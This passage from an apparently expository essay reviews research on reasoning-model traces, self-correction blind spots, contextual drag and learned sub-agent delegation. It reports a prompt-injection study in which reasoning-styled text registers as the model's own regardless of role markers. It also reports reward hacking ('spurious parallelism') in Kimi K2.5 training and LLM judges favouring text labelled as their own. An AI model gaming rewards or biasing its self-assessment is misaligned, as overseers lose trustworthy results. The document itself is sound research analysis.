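In Qwen the advantage was also temporary. The model fine-tuned on monologues ended at nearly the same accuracy as the one fine-tuned on dialogues, and the model with no fine-tuning caught up as well. Kim and colleagues argue that the unprimed model caught up by adopting questions, shifts and conflicts for itself. That is a fair reading if the counts of those behaviours measure conversation, but if they mostly measure attempted and checked sums, it amounts to saying that the model caught up by learning to play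 Countdown. According to the commentary, the gap did not close in Llama, where the monologue model levelled off at around 18%. Dialogue data may matter more for a model that starts with fewer useful habits, as Llama did compared with Qwen in the priming experiments too.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. Models fine-tuned to imitate Countdown dialogues learned to spot false claims in a set of 23,299 fact-checked political claims faster than models with no fine-tuning. This comparison had no monologue group, so any practice in writing out reasoning might have helped as much.

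The dialogues were generated by prompting a larger model to simulate a group of thinkers with distinct personas, with a note that disagreements can be helpful. This is still persona prompting, but it is used to create training data instead of being applied when the trained model is used. The result is therefore evidence that a designed division into voices can speed up learning, not that voices emerge without design.

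### Taking the words away

If a model's objections and second thoughts improve its answers, preventing them should make the answers worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, with a method they call NoWait. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on a mathematics competition and collected the words that most often introduce a second thought, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check", "again" and "oh". They then made these words practically impossible to produce by setting their scores to a large negative number before the model chose each token. They did the same for every token that contains one of the words, except where the match was accidental, as with the "oh" in "Ohio".

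NoWait is nearly a direct test of the society of thought, though the timing was coincidental. It was tested on QwQ-32B, one of Kim and colleagues' two reasoning models. It bans most of the words that their judge treats as signs of a new speaker, and also the "oh" that goes with feature 30939. QwQ's results, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Competition | Accuracy normally | Accuracy with the words banned | Change in length |
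|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | −30% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | −16% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so a change of one or two points is less than one problem per run. The AIME scores of two other models trained by reinforcement learning, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B, also changed little, and their traces were 14% to 26% shorter. Models that reason about images lost more from the ban, up to about 7 points on one test. A prompt meant to make models skip their reasoning was far more damaging than the ban. QwQ still wrote about 8,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a little over half its normal length, but its score fell to 46.67%. The test of this prompt also had a tighter length limit, which may explain some of the loss.

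Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection isn't essential to advanced reasoning, though a model can still check its work without announcing it. In an example from Qwen3-32B, the model with banned words still rejected a false solution and checked its answer against both original equations. The normal trace went through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks like "let me check again" in between. The ban removed the remarks and the repetition but left the useful checks. A defender of the society of thought could say that the critic was still there. If so, the critic is a function that some sentences perform, and it doesn't need the conversational style, which is most of what Kim and colleagues measured. Running their judge on traces produced under the ban would show how many voices it still finds.

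The ban affected distilled models quite differently. It lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned by imitation, by more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned the form of the reasoning along with its content and can't easily produce one without the other. The steering experiment also used a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, as did the study that resampled single sentences and found that expressions of doubt strongly affect the final answer. Much of the evidence that these phrases have an effect therefore comes from models that learned by copying them. The models that matter for a claim about emergence are those that developed their own way of reasoning under an outcome reward, and they seem to depend on the phrases much less.

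### Style and computation

This relates to an older dispute about whether a trace records what the model computes. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues have argued that people should not read intermediate tokens as thoughts, because the tokens can help a model reach the right answer without meaning to the model what they mean to a reader. On this view, a "hmm" is not evidence of hesitation. Some results on Countdown fit this argument. Priming a model with traces that always end in a wrong answer worked as well as priming it with correct ones, so the model was learning something other than the solutions. However, blocking attention to particular sentences changes what a model writes later, which suggests that the words are not just decoration. Both sides could be right about different sentences in the same trace.

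Kim and colleagues argue that the dialogue is more than style because it is more frequent on hard problems, it statistically accounts for part of the accuracy advantage, and steering it changes accuracy. Each of these findings has the weaknesses described above, but together they make it unlikely that the conversational wording is unrelated to good reasoning. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

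The LessWrong commentary gives three possible explanations that all fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful and repeat them. It may have internal representations of distinct reasoners that take turns being active. Or it may combine several hypotheses and strategies in its activations and produce conversation-like text as a by-product. The first explanation requires only next-token prediction and a reward, and NoWait suggests that the patterns are partly dispensable. Only the second would involve "roles" in a strong sense. Testing it would require something like the experiment with the simulated ant. Researchers would find a state in the residual stream that lasts as long as one voice is speaking, overwrite it with another voice's state, and see whether the text continues in the second voice's manner. Steering a single feature for surprise at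 every token falls well short of that test.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that reasoning models, including R1, generally do no better on questions about what other people believe than their counterparts without reasoning, such as V3. One might expect R1 to be good at these questions if it reasoned by simulating other minds. I would be wary of putting much weight on this result, though. R1 improved dramatically on one of the tests when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format was part of the problem. Tracking what a character in a story knows is also a different skill from arguing both sides of an arithmetic problem.

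Later accounts of the paper have tended to be less cautious than the paper itself. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 444*, summarised it as evidence that language models "simulate multiple personalities". *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites the idea as part of the motivation for studying separate models that discuss questions of their own choosing. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the paper, make the strongest claim. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like R1 and QwQ on hard reasoning tasks. The experiments don't support a claim that strong. The interventions used models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on Countdown, and the analysis of R1 and QwQ themselves was statistical and attributed roughly a fifth of the advantage to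 social behaviours.

The essay also states that nobody trained these models to produce societies of thought. This is only partly true of R1, which had learned to imitate conversational examples, so R1-Zero would have been a better model to study.

Evans and colleagues depart from the bitter-lesson argument on design. They compare a current reasoning model's trace to the transcript of a town hall meeting, a single conversation without the hierarchy, specialisation and division of labour of an effective group. They want developers to add these, drawing on a century of research on human teams, so that brainstorming and devil's advocacy become "designed features" instead of accidents of training. They also imagine a voice that, when it can't solve a subproblem, starts a subordinate society to work on it, which could do the same in turn. The essay offers no experiment on this, and a voice in a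 shared stream can't do it because it has no context of its own to hand over or keep.

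## How roles and errors get mixed up within a single stream

When several voices share one stream, the model has to work out which of them it is continuing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave an early explanation of why predicting text calls for this kind of inference. People wrote the training documents to achieve something, but the model sees only their words. It can predict the next word better if it infers what sort of person wrote the text so far and what they wanted. Andreas argues that language models do represent these properties, and that the representations influence what the models write next. This is much like the grid transformer's belief about a hidden subgoal, except that the model is inferring an author. A document with one author gives the model plenty of evidence about that author, but in a stream shared by several voices the author may change every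 few sentences, which leaves less evidence about who is writing at any point.

### Markers, position and style

Chat software marks each message in the stream with its role, such as user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. These markers are meant to show who is speaking, but models also use other cues. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) studied models trained to tell a developer's instructions from a user's text, and found that models trained on one dataset relied on the type of task. With another dataset, they relied on position, treating early text as instructions and later text as data, although the markers would have given the right answer.

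Style can be a stronger cue to a text's role than the markers. Text that reads like reasoning apparently registers in the network as the model's own reasoning, whatever its markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a probe to identify the role from the activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text. It gave the model's reasoning 83% when the markers were removed and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's.

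*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions and placed each one in an assistant, a user and a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version were clearly different from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. No model without the distinct activations could identify the writer. When the researchers replaced those activations with values from the user version in six models, the models lost this ability.

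One of the seven is gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues also examined. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues removed every difference in style, whereas Ye and colleagues made style conflict with the markers. The markers matter when nothing contradicts them. Even then, the mark can depend on trivial formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's software adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When the model answered directly, removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

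Voices within a chain of thought lack even these markers. A proposal and the objection to it are both part of the assistant's reasoning, so only style, position and content distinguish them. Both also count as the model's own text, where models are less likely to correct errors than in other text.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition it was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 is 3" to real mistakes from multi-step solutions. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the correct final answer, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

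$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because 28 is 65% less than 80. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of their own errors but didn't use it.

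Tsui traces this to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets examined, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however", while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces shrank its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89%, with no training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of planted errors in its own text, and adding "Wait" raised this to 87%. The finding that banning "wait" hardly hurt QwQ-32B is consistent with these results, because QwQ had already learned to check its work and could do so without the word.

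Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a different measure in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They put a wrong claim in the model's earlier thoughts, then repeated it word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory, and counted how often the model explicitly called it wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 0% without relabelling to 60% with the user label and 87% with the memory label. In a control on another model, repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts barely raised the rate. However, DeepSeek-R1 called the claim wrong every time under every label, and gpt-oss-20b did so 77% of the time without relabelling, which did not significantly increase the rate.

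Chen and colleagues measured what the models wrote, and relabelling hardly changed the models' final answers, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in three models distilled from R1. On grade-school problems with planted errors, these models reached the right answer while leaving the error in the trace in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Silent corrections can't explain the blind spot Tsui reported, though, because Tsui scored final answers and would have counted them as successes.

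The planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, and possibly more, but relabeling most of these errors wasn't enough to get them caught. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly concludes that four small models mainly fail to notice errors while writing. Inserted expressions of doubt steered the models away from wrong paths, but even when the error had been located, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

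Labels still affect judgement in more recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Scoring a finished text is a different task from correcting a chain of thought, but the result suggests that training for reasoning hasn't entirely removed the label's effect.

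### Errors that lead to more errors

An uncorrected error stays in the context, where it can affect later steps that don't logically depend on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common words with a number for each. At every turn the model gets one word and must add its number to a running total. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect record falls to one half is

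$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With a per-step accuracy p of 99%, H is about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below one half within 15 steps, which corresponds to a p of about 95%, so its per-step accuracy was falling over the run.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text alone. To test whether earlier errors also contributed, the researchers rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They scored each new step by whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an old error did not automatically make the next step wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them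 worse. This is probably because models are trained to continue text in keeping with what came before, so they follow errors with more errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this setup, though, the software deleted the reasoning from previous turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. The result shows that these models can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns, but not that they can ignore a wrong step earlier in the same chain of thought.

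Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, came closer to testing that. They gave reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, told them to check the solution, and asked for a new one. The table shows the models' accuracy on 21 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |
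| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The strongest models lost little or nothing on this competition and three others. The smaller ones lost a lot, even though they didn't have the disadvantage of having written the draft themselves.

The researchers looked for the cause in the Game of 24, a version of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the puzzles with no draft, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. This was still true when the models were told that the draft was wrong, and generally also when they had just judged it wrong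 themselves. After judging the draft wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B didn't.

Qwen3 ignores old errors in a running total but not in the Game of 24, perhaps because adding up a list is a fixed procedure that the model can repeat from the start. In the Game of 24, it has to choose which combinations to try, and a draft can influence that choice even after the model has rejected the draft's conclusion.

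### Dropping a good idea too early

Too many objections can also be a problem within a stream. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "underthinking" to describe a model dropping a promising approach before working it out. They had a language model divide responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into lines of thought, often introduced by words like "alternatively". Incorrect responses contained 418% more switches between thoughts than correct ones, and 225% more tokens.

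That could just mean that a model that is stuck tries more things. To show that it had given up good ideas, the researchers had two other models judge whether each abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. They found at least one such thought in over 70% of incorrect responses. But in a test of this method, it wrongly approved about 18% of bad thoughts. If those mistakes are independent, a response with ten bad thoughts would contain at least one falsely approved thought with probability

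$$1 - 0.82^{10} \approx 86\%$$

The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Lowering the scores of switching words during the first 600 tokens of each thought made the models stay with an idea for longer. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. In DeepSeek-R1, the number of switching words fell by more than half, from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Premature switching seems to have hurt QwQ-32B-Preview noticeably but R1 only slightly, since most of R1's switches were justified or harmless.

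Researchers still find the pattern in other reasoning models. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that models distilled from R1 underthink more on harder problems and in wrong answers, and *SteadyThought* (2026) treats underthinking as an unsolved problem in Qwen3-8B. These models are small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 still underthink.

Switching ideas also has a bigger downside in a single stream than in a team, because work on the old idea stops unless the model returns to it, whereas another team member could continue it.

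### A checker that has read everything

The blind spot and self-conditioning have a common cause. Any voice that checks a proposal in the same stream has the whole proposal in its context, including the wrong parts, and its text is a continuation of that proposal. Consider the Countdown puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, and suppose the stream contains a slip:

> 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 9. Then 9 × 4 = 36, which is too big. Let me check that. 9 × 4 is 36, and 36 isn't 32, so this grouping doesn't work.

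The second voice starts at "Let me check that". Its arithmetic is right, but it rejects the correct solution because it took the 9 from the first voice. A checker given only the puzzle and the expression (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 would have had to do the addition itself, and would probably have got 8.

The errors of the two voices are therefore correlated, which makes the second voice less useful than it looks. The chance that an error gets through is

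$$P(\text{error survives}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{error})$$

If the proposer makes an error in 20% of attempts and a checker that starts afresh misses 20% of errors, 4% of attempts end with an undetected error. If the checker instead shares the stream and has a blind spot of 64.5%, it catches about 28% of errors rather than 80%, and about 14% of attempts end with an undetected error. Cheng and colleagues observed an extreme case in which GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it repeatedly revised its own previous answer, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

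*Cross-Context Review* (2026) accordingly proposes reviewing a model's work in a separate session, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A less drastic remedy is to divide the stream into separate thoughts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models find their own errors more easily when they write their reasoning this way than as continuous text. But a fresh context removes only one reason the two voices' errors are correlated. If both voices come from the same network, they also have the same gaps in knowledge, which may be why Tsui's models caught so few of their own natural errors even when those errors were presented as someone else's.

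The shared stream also has an advantage, because each voice can read everything the others wrote. In the example, the line "5 + 3 = 9" is still there, so a better checker could go back and find the slip. A separate checker that received only "this grouping gives 36" could find that the result was wrong but not why. The model in the hexadecimal example relied on access to its earlier steps when it rechecked its conversion.

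In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, correct drafts generally improved accuracy and wrong ones reduced it. It is hard to remove the harm without losing the benefit. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to reuse a draft it had judged correct and to start over when it found an error. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, this raised its accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

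## How models learn to hand subtasks to separate contexts

An agent working in a separate context can't be misled by a wrong draft it never sees. In hand-built teams, a developer provides this protection by deciding what each agent reads. Several groups have instead trained models to decide when to open a fresh context, what to put in it and what to bring back. A model working in such a context is literally a sub-agent, but systems differ in how much of the division of work was learned in training and how much was set up by people.

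### Spawning and joining in Countdown

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a small transformer two operations that it can write while reasoning. The first, spawn(msgs), starts one child context for each message in a list, and each child receives only its own message. A child finishes by writing the second, join(msg), which returns a result to the parent. The parent resumes when every child has finished. These operations work like call and return in recursive models, except that several children can run at the same time.

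In the Countdown puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, a parent might write something like this (in simplified notation):

> spawn("reach 32 from 5, 3 and 4, after 30 − 25 = 5"; "reach 32 from 28, 30 and 4, after 25 + 3 = 28")

The first child tries a few sums, finds (5 + 3) × 4 and returns it. The second child works through the combinations of 28, 30 and 4, none of which gives 32, and returns no solution. Neither child's failed attempts enter the parent's context.

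Both children have the same target as the parent. They split up the search, and one success is enough. "Make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" would instead be a subgoal, because the parent would still have to use the result. Sharing a target probably makes delegation easier to learn, because the parent doesn't have to invent intermediate targets or combine partial results.

Pan and colleagues trained the 228-million-parameter transformer from scratch to imitate 500,000 traces generated by a conventional search program, which also chose the branches to hand to children. For comparison, they trained a second transformer on serial traces from an updated version of the Stream of Search program. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. With a 4,096-token context window each, the parallel model solved 83.4% of puzzles and the serial model solved 60.0%.

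That comparison gives both models the same size of context window, but the parallel model uses more tokens in total. It used one parent and an average of 8.2 children, with about 1,800 tokens in each context, or roughly 16,000 tokens per puzzle. That is about four times as many as the serial model could write.

Pan and colleagues also compared the models at equal total tokens, before reinforcement learning. With about 20,000 tokens per puzzle, the parallel model solved 80.1%, while a majority vote among seven serial attempts solved 66.6%. Best-of-N, which counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt is right, reached only 68.4% with eight serial attempts and about 24,000 tokens. Independent attempts can waste tokens by searching the same branches, which a parent can avoid by giving each child a different branch. Below about 4,000 tokens, the serial model did better because the parallel model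 spends some of its tokens managing children.

The parallel model was also more accurate for the same waiting time, scoring 75.2% against 57.3% at about five seconds per puzzle, but its children ran on seven additional GPUs.

### More children, but no better searching

Reinforcement learning raised the parallel model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. Over the same training, the average number of children rose from 6.1 to 8.2 and the average context grew from 1,471 to 1,796 tokens. The model might have learned to search more cleverly or just to search more. To test which, Pan and colleagues told the model to use ten children, and its accuracy was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after.

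Nearly all of the gain came from starting more children. The reward did not penalize token use, so the model had reason to start another child whenever it might help. The model learned that a broader search works better in Countdown, but a user could have got the same improvement by setting the number of children to ten. The serial model gained only 2.7 points from the same kind of training, probably because its context window left less room to expand the search.

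The model therefore learned most of the skill in the imitation stage. Pan and colleagues would like to drop that stage and apply reinforcement learning directly to a strong pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to write spawn or join, so reinforcement learning would have no such behavior to strengthen.

### Finding the first examples for harder mathematics

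In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Base parallel reasoning, in which the model pauses at a difficult step, pursues several paths at once, summarises them and goes on. When they prompted a stronger model to write such solutions, it produced the right format for 83.7% of grade-school problems and for none of the competition problems. They therefore used the easy solutions, from a set of about 7,000 problems, to teach only the format, and relied on reinforcement learning to extend it to harder problems.

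The best version's first round of reinforcement learning used easy problems and rewarded a solution only if it was correct and contained at least one parallel block. The last round used hard problems and rewarded accuracy alone. This version averaged 48.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same hard problems. The 8.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to 45.1%.

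Training for correct answers removed most of the parallel blocks that people had built in. After imitation, 95.6% of solutions contained a parallel block. By the end of training, the share had fallen to 27.3% in the best version and 13.6% in another version that was never rewarded for using them. Adding a direct reward for the blocks to that second version kept them in 80.3% of its solutions, but its accuracy on one competition, AMC 2023, was 59.4% instead of 69.7%.

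The blocks that remained may have been the useful ones. As training went on, they moved towards the end of the solution, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as the model shifting from exploring to checking an answer it already has. Zheng and colleagues also tried rewarding parallel blocks at intervals for 200 steps and then rewarding only accuracy. In the second phase the blocks became rarer while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, higher than ordinary training reached. Zheng's group calls the temporary structure a scaffold, but the peak of a fluctuating curve on a 30-problem test is weak evidence that it helped.

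The best version also did not strictly isolate the paths from one another, and in every version the main line could read everything the paths wrote. The best version's paths are therefore closer to parts of one shared chain of thought than to sub-agents. Two versions that enforced isolation between paths averaged about 47%.

In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed up Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length. They collected 53,000 of the model's own serial traces and had GPT-5 find stretches that did not depend on each other and rewrite them as separate threads, changing as little else as possible. This yielded 959 usable examples. After fine-tuning on them, the model attempted all 53,000 problems in the new format. The researchers kept 17,491 correct and well-formed traces for another round of fine-tuning, so most of the examples came from the model itself.

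A thread can't see the other threads while it runs, but the main line reads all of them afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned

$$r = 1 + \min(0.5\,\eta,\ 0.2), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

Here L_total is the number of tokens in the whole trace, and L_longest is the number that must be generated one after another, which the user has to wait for. If a correct trace has 10,000 tokens and 8,000 of them must be serial, η is 0.2 and the reward is 1.1. Cutting the serial part to 6,000 tokens raises the reward to its maximum of 1.2.

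This small bonus worked badly with DeepSeek's scoring method, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When every attempt at a problem is correct, only the speed bonuses differ, and the division magnifies those differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong. Training then favored speed over accuracy. The model scored 74.8% on AIME 2024 with the division and 79.9% without it.

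The final model averaged 71.9% across six tests, compared with 72.2% for a serial model trained with the same reinforcement learning. The number of tokens that had to be generated in sequence fell from 15,100 to 13,200, a speedup of 1.14. The average of the per-problem speedups was 1.22, and 1.53 on the most favourable test. In wall-clock time, the speedup on 50 problems was also 1.14, using four GPUs instead of one. Most reasoning traces contain branches that could run in parallel, but the speedup depends on how long those branches are relative to the steps that must run in order.

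### An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

The benefits of delegation may be harder to see in mathematical reasoning than in web research, which has more independent parts and fills a context quickly because every page the model reads goes into it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a trillion-parameter model to delegate this kind of work and calls the resulting system Agent Swarm. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the method.

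The orchestrator has the usual tools for searching the web, reading pages and running code. It also has one tool that creates a sub-agent from a name and instructions the orchestrator writes, and another that assigns the sub-agent a task. The sub-agent works in its own context and sends back a single message.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in its training, and the training process treats their messages as outside information, much like a web page. Moonshot froze them partly because training everything together was unstable and partly to avoid a credit problem. If twenty sub-agents contributed to a correct answer but three of them were wrong, a shared reward would reinforce those three agents' mistakes too. Pan and colleagues and Lian and colleagues accept that risk and train every thread on the result. Frozen sub-agents,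 however, can't learn to write more useful reports. The credit problem is harder to avoid when several agents learn from one reward without an orchestrator.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The other two are there because of two ways in which training can go wrong.

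One problem is serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose it succeeds in 40% of attempts when working alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it hasn't yet learned to write good instructions. Attempts that delegate then score below average, so training makes them rarer, even if practice would have raised their success rate to 60%. The reward term r_parallel adds a bonus for starting sub-agents. With a bonus of 0.2, the average reward is 0.5 for delegating and 0.4 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising delegation.

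The bonus creates the opposite problem, which *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator can earn the bonus by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. This is reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. The term r_finish therefore rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The orchestrator can presumably still earn this reward by handing out trivial subtasks. But the weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end neither trick earns anything.

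Because the parallel bonus is gradually removed, an orchestrator that keeps delegating presumably gets better results by doing so. However, if every attempt already delegates by the time the bonus is gone, the habit could persist simply because no attempt tries working alone. *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rise together, but it includes no run without the bonus, so we don't know whether rewarding the outcome alone would have been enough to teach the model to delegate.

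### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limited how long the orchestrator could take, using a measure that favours parallel work. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator takes a step, usually just one, and may start a group of sub-agents that run together. The stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

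S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i is the number taken by sub-agent i. The cost of 62 steps of work then depends on how the orchestrator divides them:

| Division of the work | Critical steps |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator does all 62 steps itself | 62 |
| Sub-agents of 10 and 12 steps, then one of 40 | (1 + 12) + (1 + 40) = 54 |
| Sub-agents of 10, 12 and 40 steps together | 1 + 40 = 41 |
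| Sub-agents of 20, 21 and 21 steps together | 1 + 21 = 22 |

Only the even split would finish within a limit of 30 critical steps. An orchestrator gains little from starting more sub-agents unless that shortens the longest job, so under this limit it does better if it can estimate in advance how much work each part will take.

The measure counts the time a user waits, not the total amount of work. Three sub-agents that all carry out the same 21-step search also count as 22 steps, as do 50 of them. Training an orchestrator on this measure therefore rewards it only for reducing the wait.

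### Tasks that favour delegation

The training tasks also encouraged the model to work in parallel, although the prompts did not tell it to. Moonshot built tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required a wide search through many independent sources, some required several lines of reasoning that come together only at the end, and others involved analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files.

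This is a subtler kind of design than a planner prompt, and it leaves the particular division to the model. But the model did not always have to infer from the task that it should delegate. In the evaluations, under the task-assigning tool's description, the model could launch several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". In the report's main demonstration, K2.5 analyses 24 hours of video-game footage by starting 32 sub-agents, one for each file. According to its reasoning, an instruction file calls for parallel sub-agents on videos of 25 megabytes or more. The orchestrator still had to write the assignments and assemble the results, but the basic division came from a written rule and from how the footage had already been split into files.

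The step limits on BrowseComp, a test of difficult questions that require extensive web research, also left the model little choice but to delegate. The orchestrator could take only 15 steps, while each sub-agent could take 100. An orchestrator that worked alone would soon have run out of steps. Heavy delegation on this test is therefore weak evidence that the model chose to delegate, though the test can still show how well the model delegates.

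The orchestrator did decide how many sub-agents to create and what to call them. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* mentions roles such as "AI researcher", "physics researcher" and "fact-checker". In one demonstration, the model created 100 sub-agents to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. No developer had written the roles in advance. But the roles are familiar human job titles given to copies of the same frozen model, so they look like structure the model picked up from human writing. An easy test of whether the titles matter would be to replace each one with a number and keep the sub-agent's task the same.

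### How much the swarm adds

*Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm raises the BrowseComp score by 17.8 percentage points, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Most of that gain has little to do with using several agents. The single agent that scored 60.6% had a context of 256,000 tokens, and any task that overflowed it counted as a failure. The Kimi Team also ran a single agent with discard-all, a crude form of context management that deletes the history when the context gets too full and lets the agent continue. Moonshot AI's announcement of the next model, *Kimi K2.6*, repeats the comparison.

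| Setting on BrowseComp | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, overflow counts as failure | 60.6% | not given |
| One agent with discard-all | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| Agent Swarm | 78.4% | 86.3% |

Discard-all recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points, and the swarm adds another 3.5. With K2.6 the swarm adds 3.1. The K2.5 scores come from a single run of the test, so the 3.5-point gain isn't very precise. The theory of recursive models might lead one to expect a small gain, because it gives a team with a fixed number of levels no more power than one agent that summarises its context well, though discard-all doesn't summarise at all.

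The gains look larger on two other benchmarks. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, but the single agent again had no context management. On Moonshot's own set of large tasks, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%. The company designed those tasks to reward parallel work, so the result shows that the method works on tasks suited to it but not how common such tasks are.

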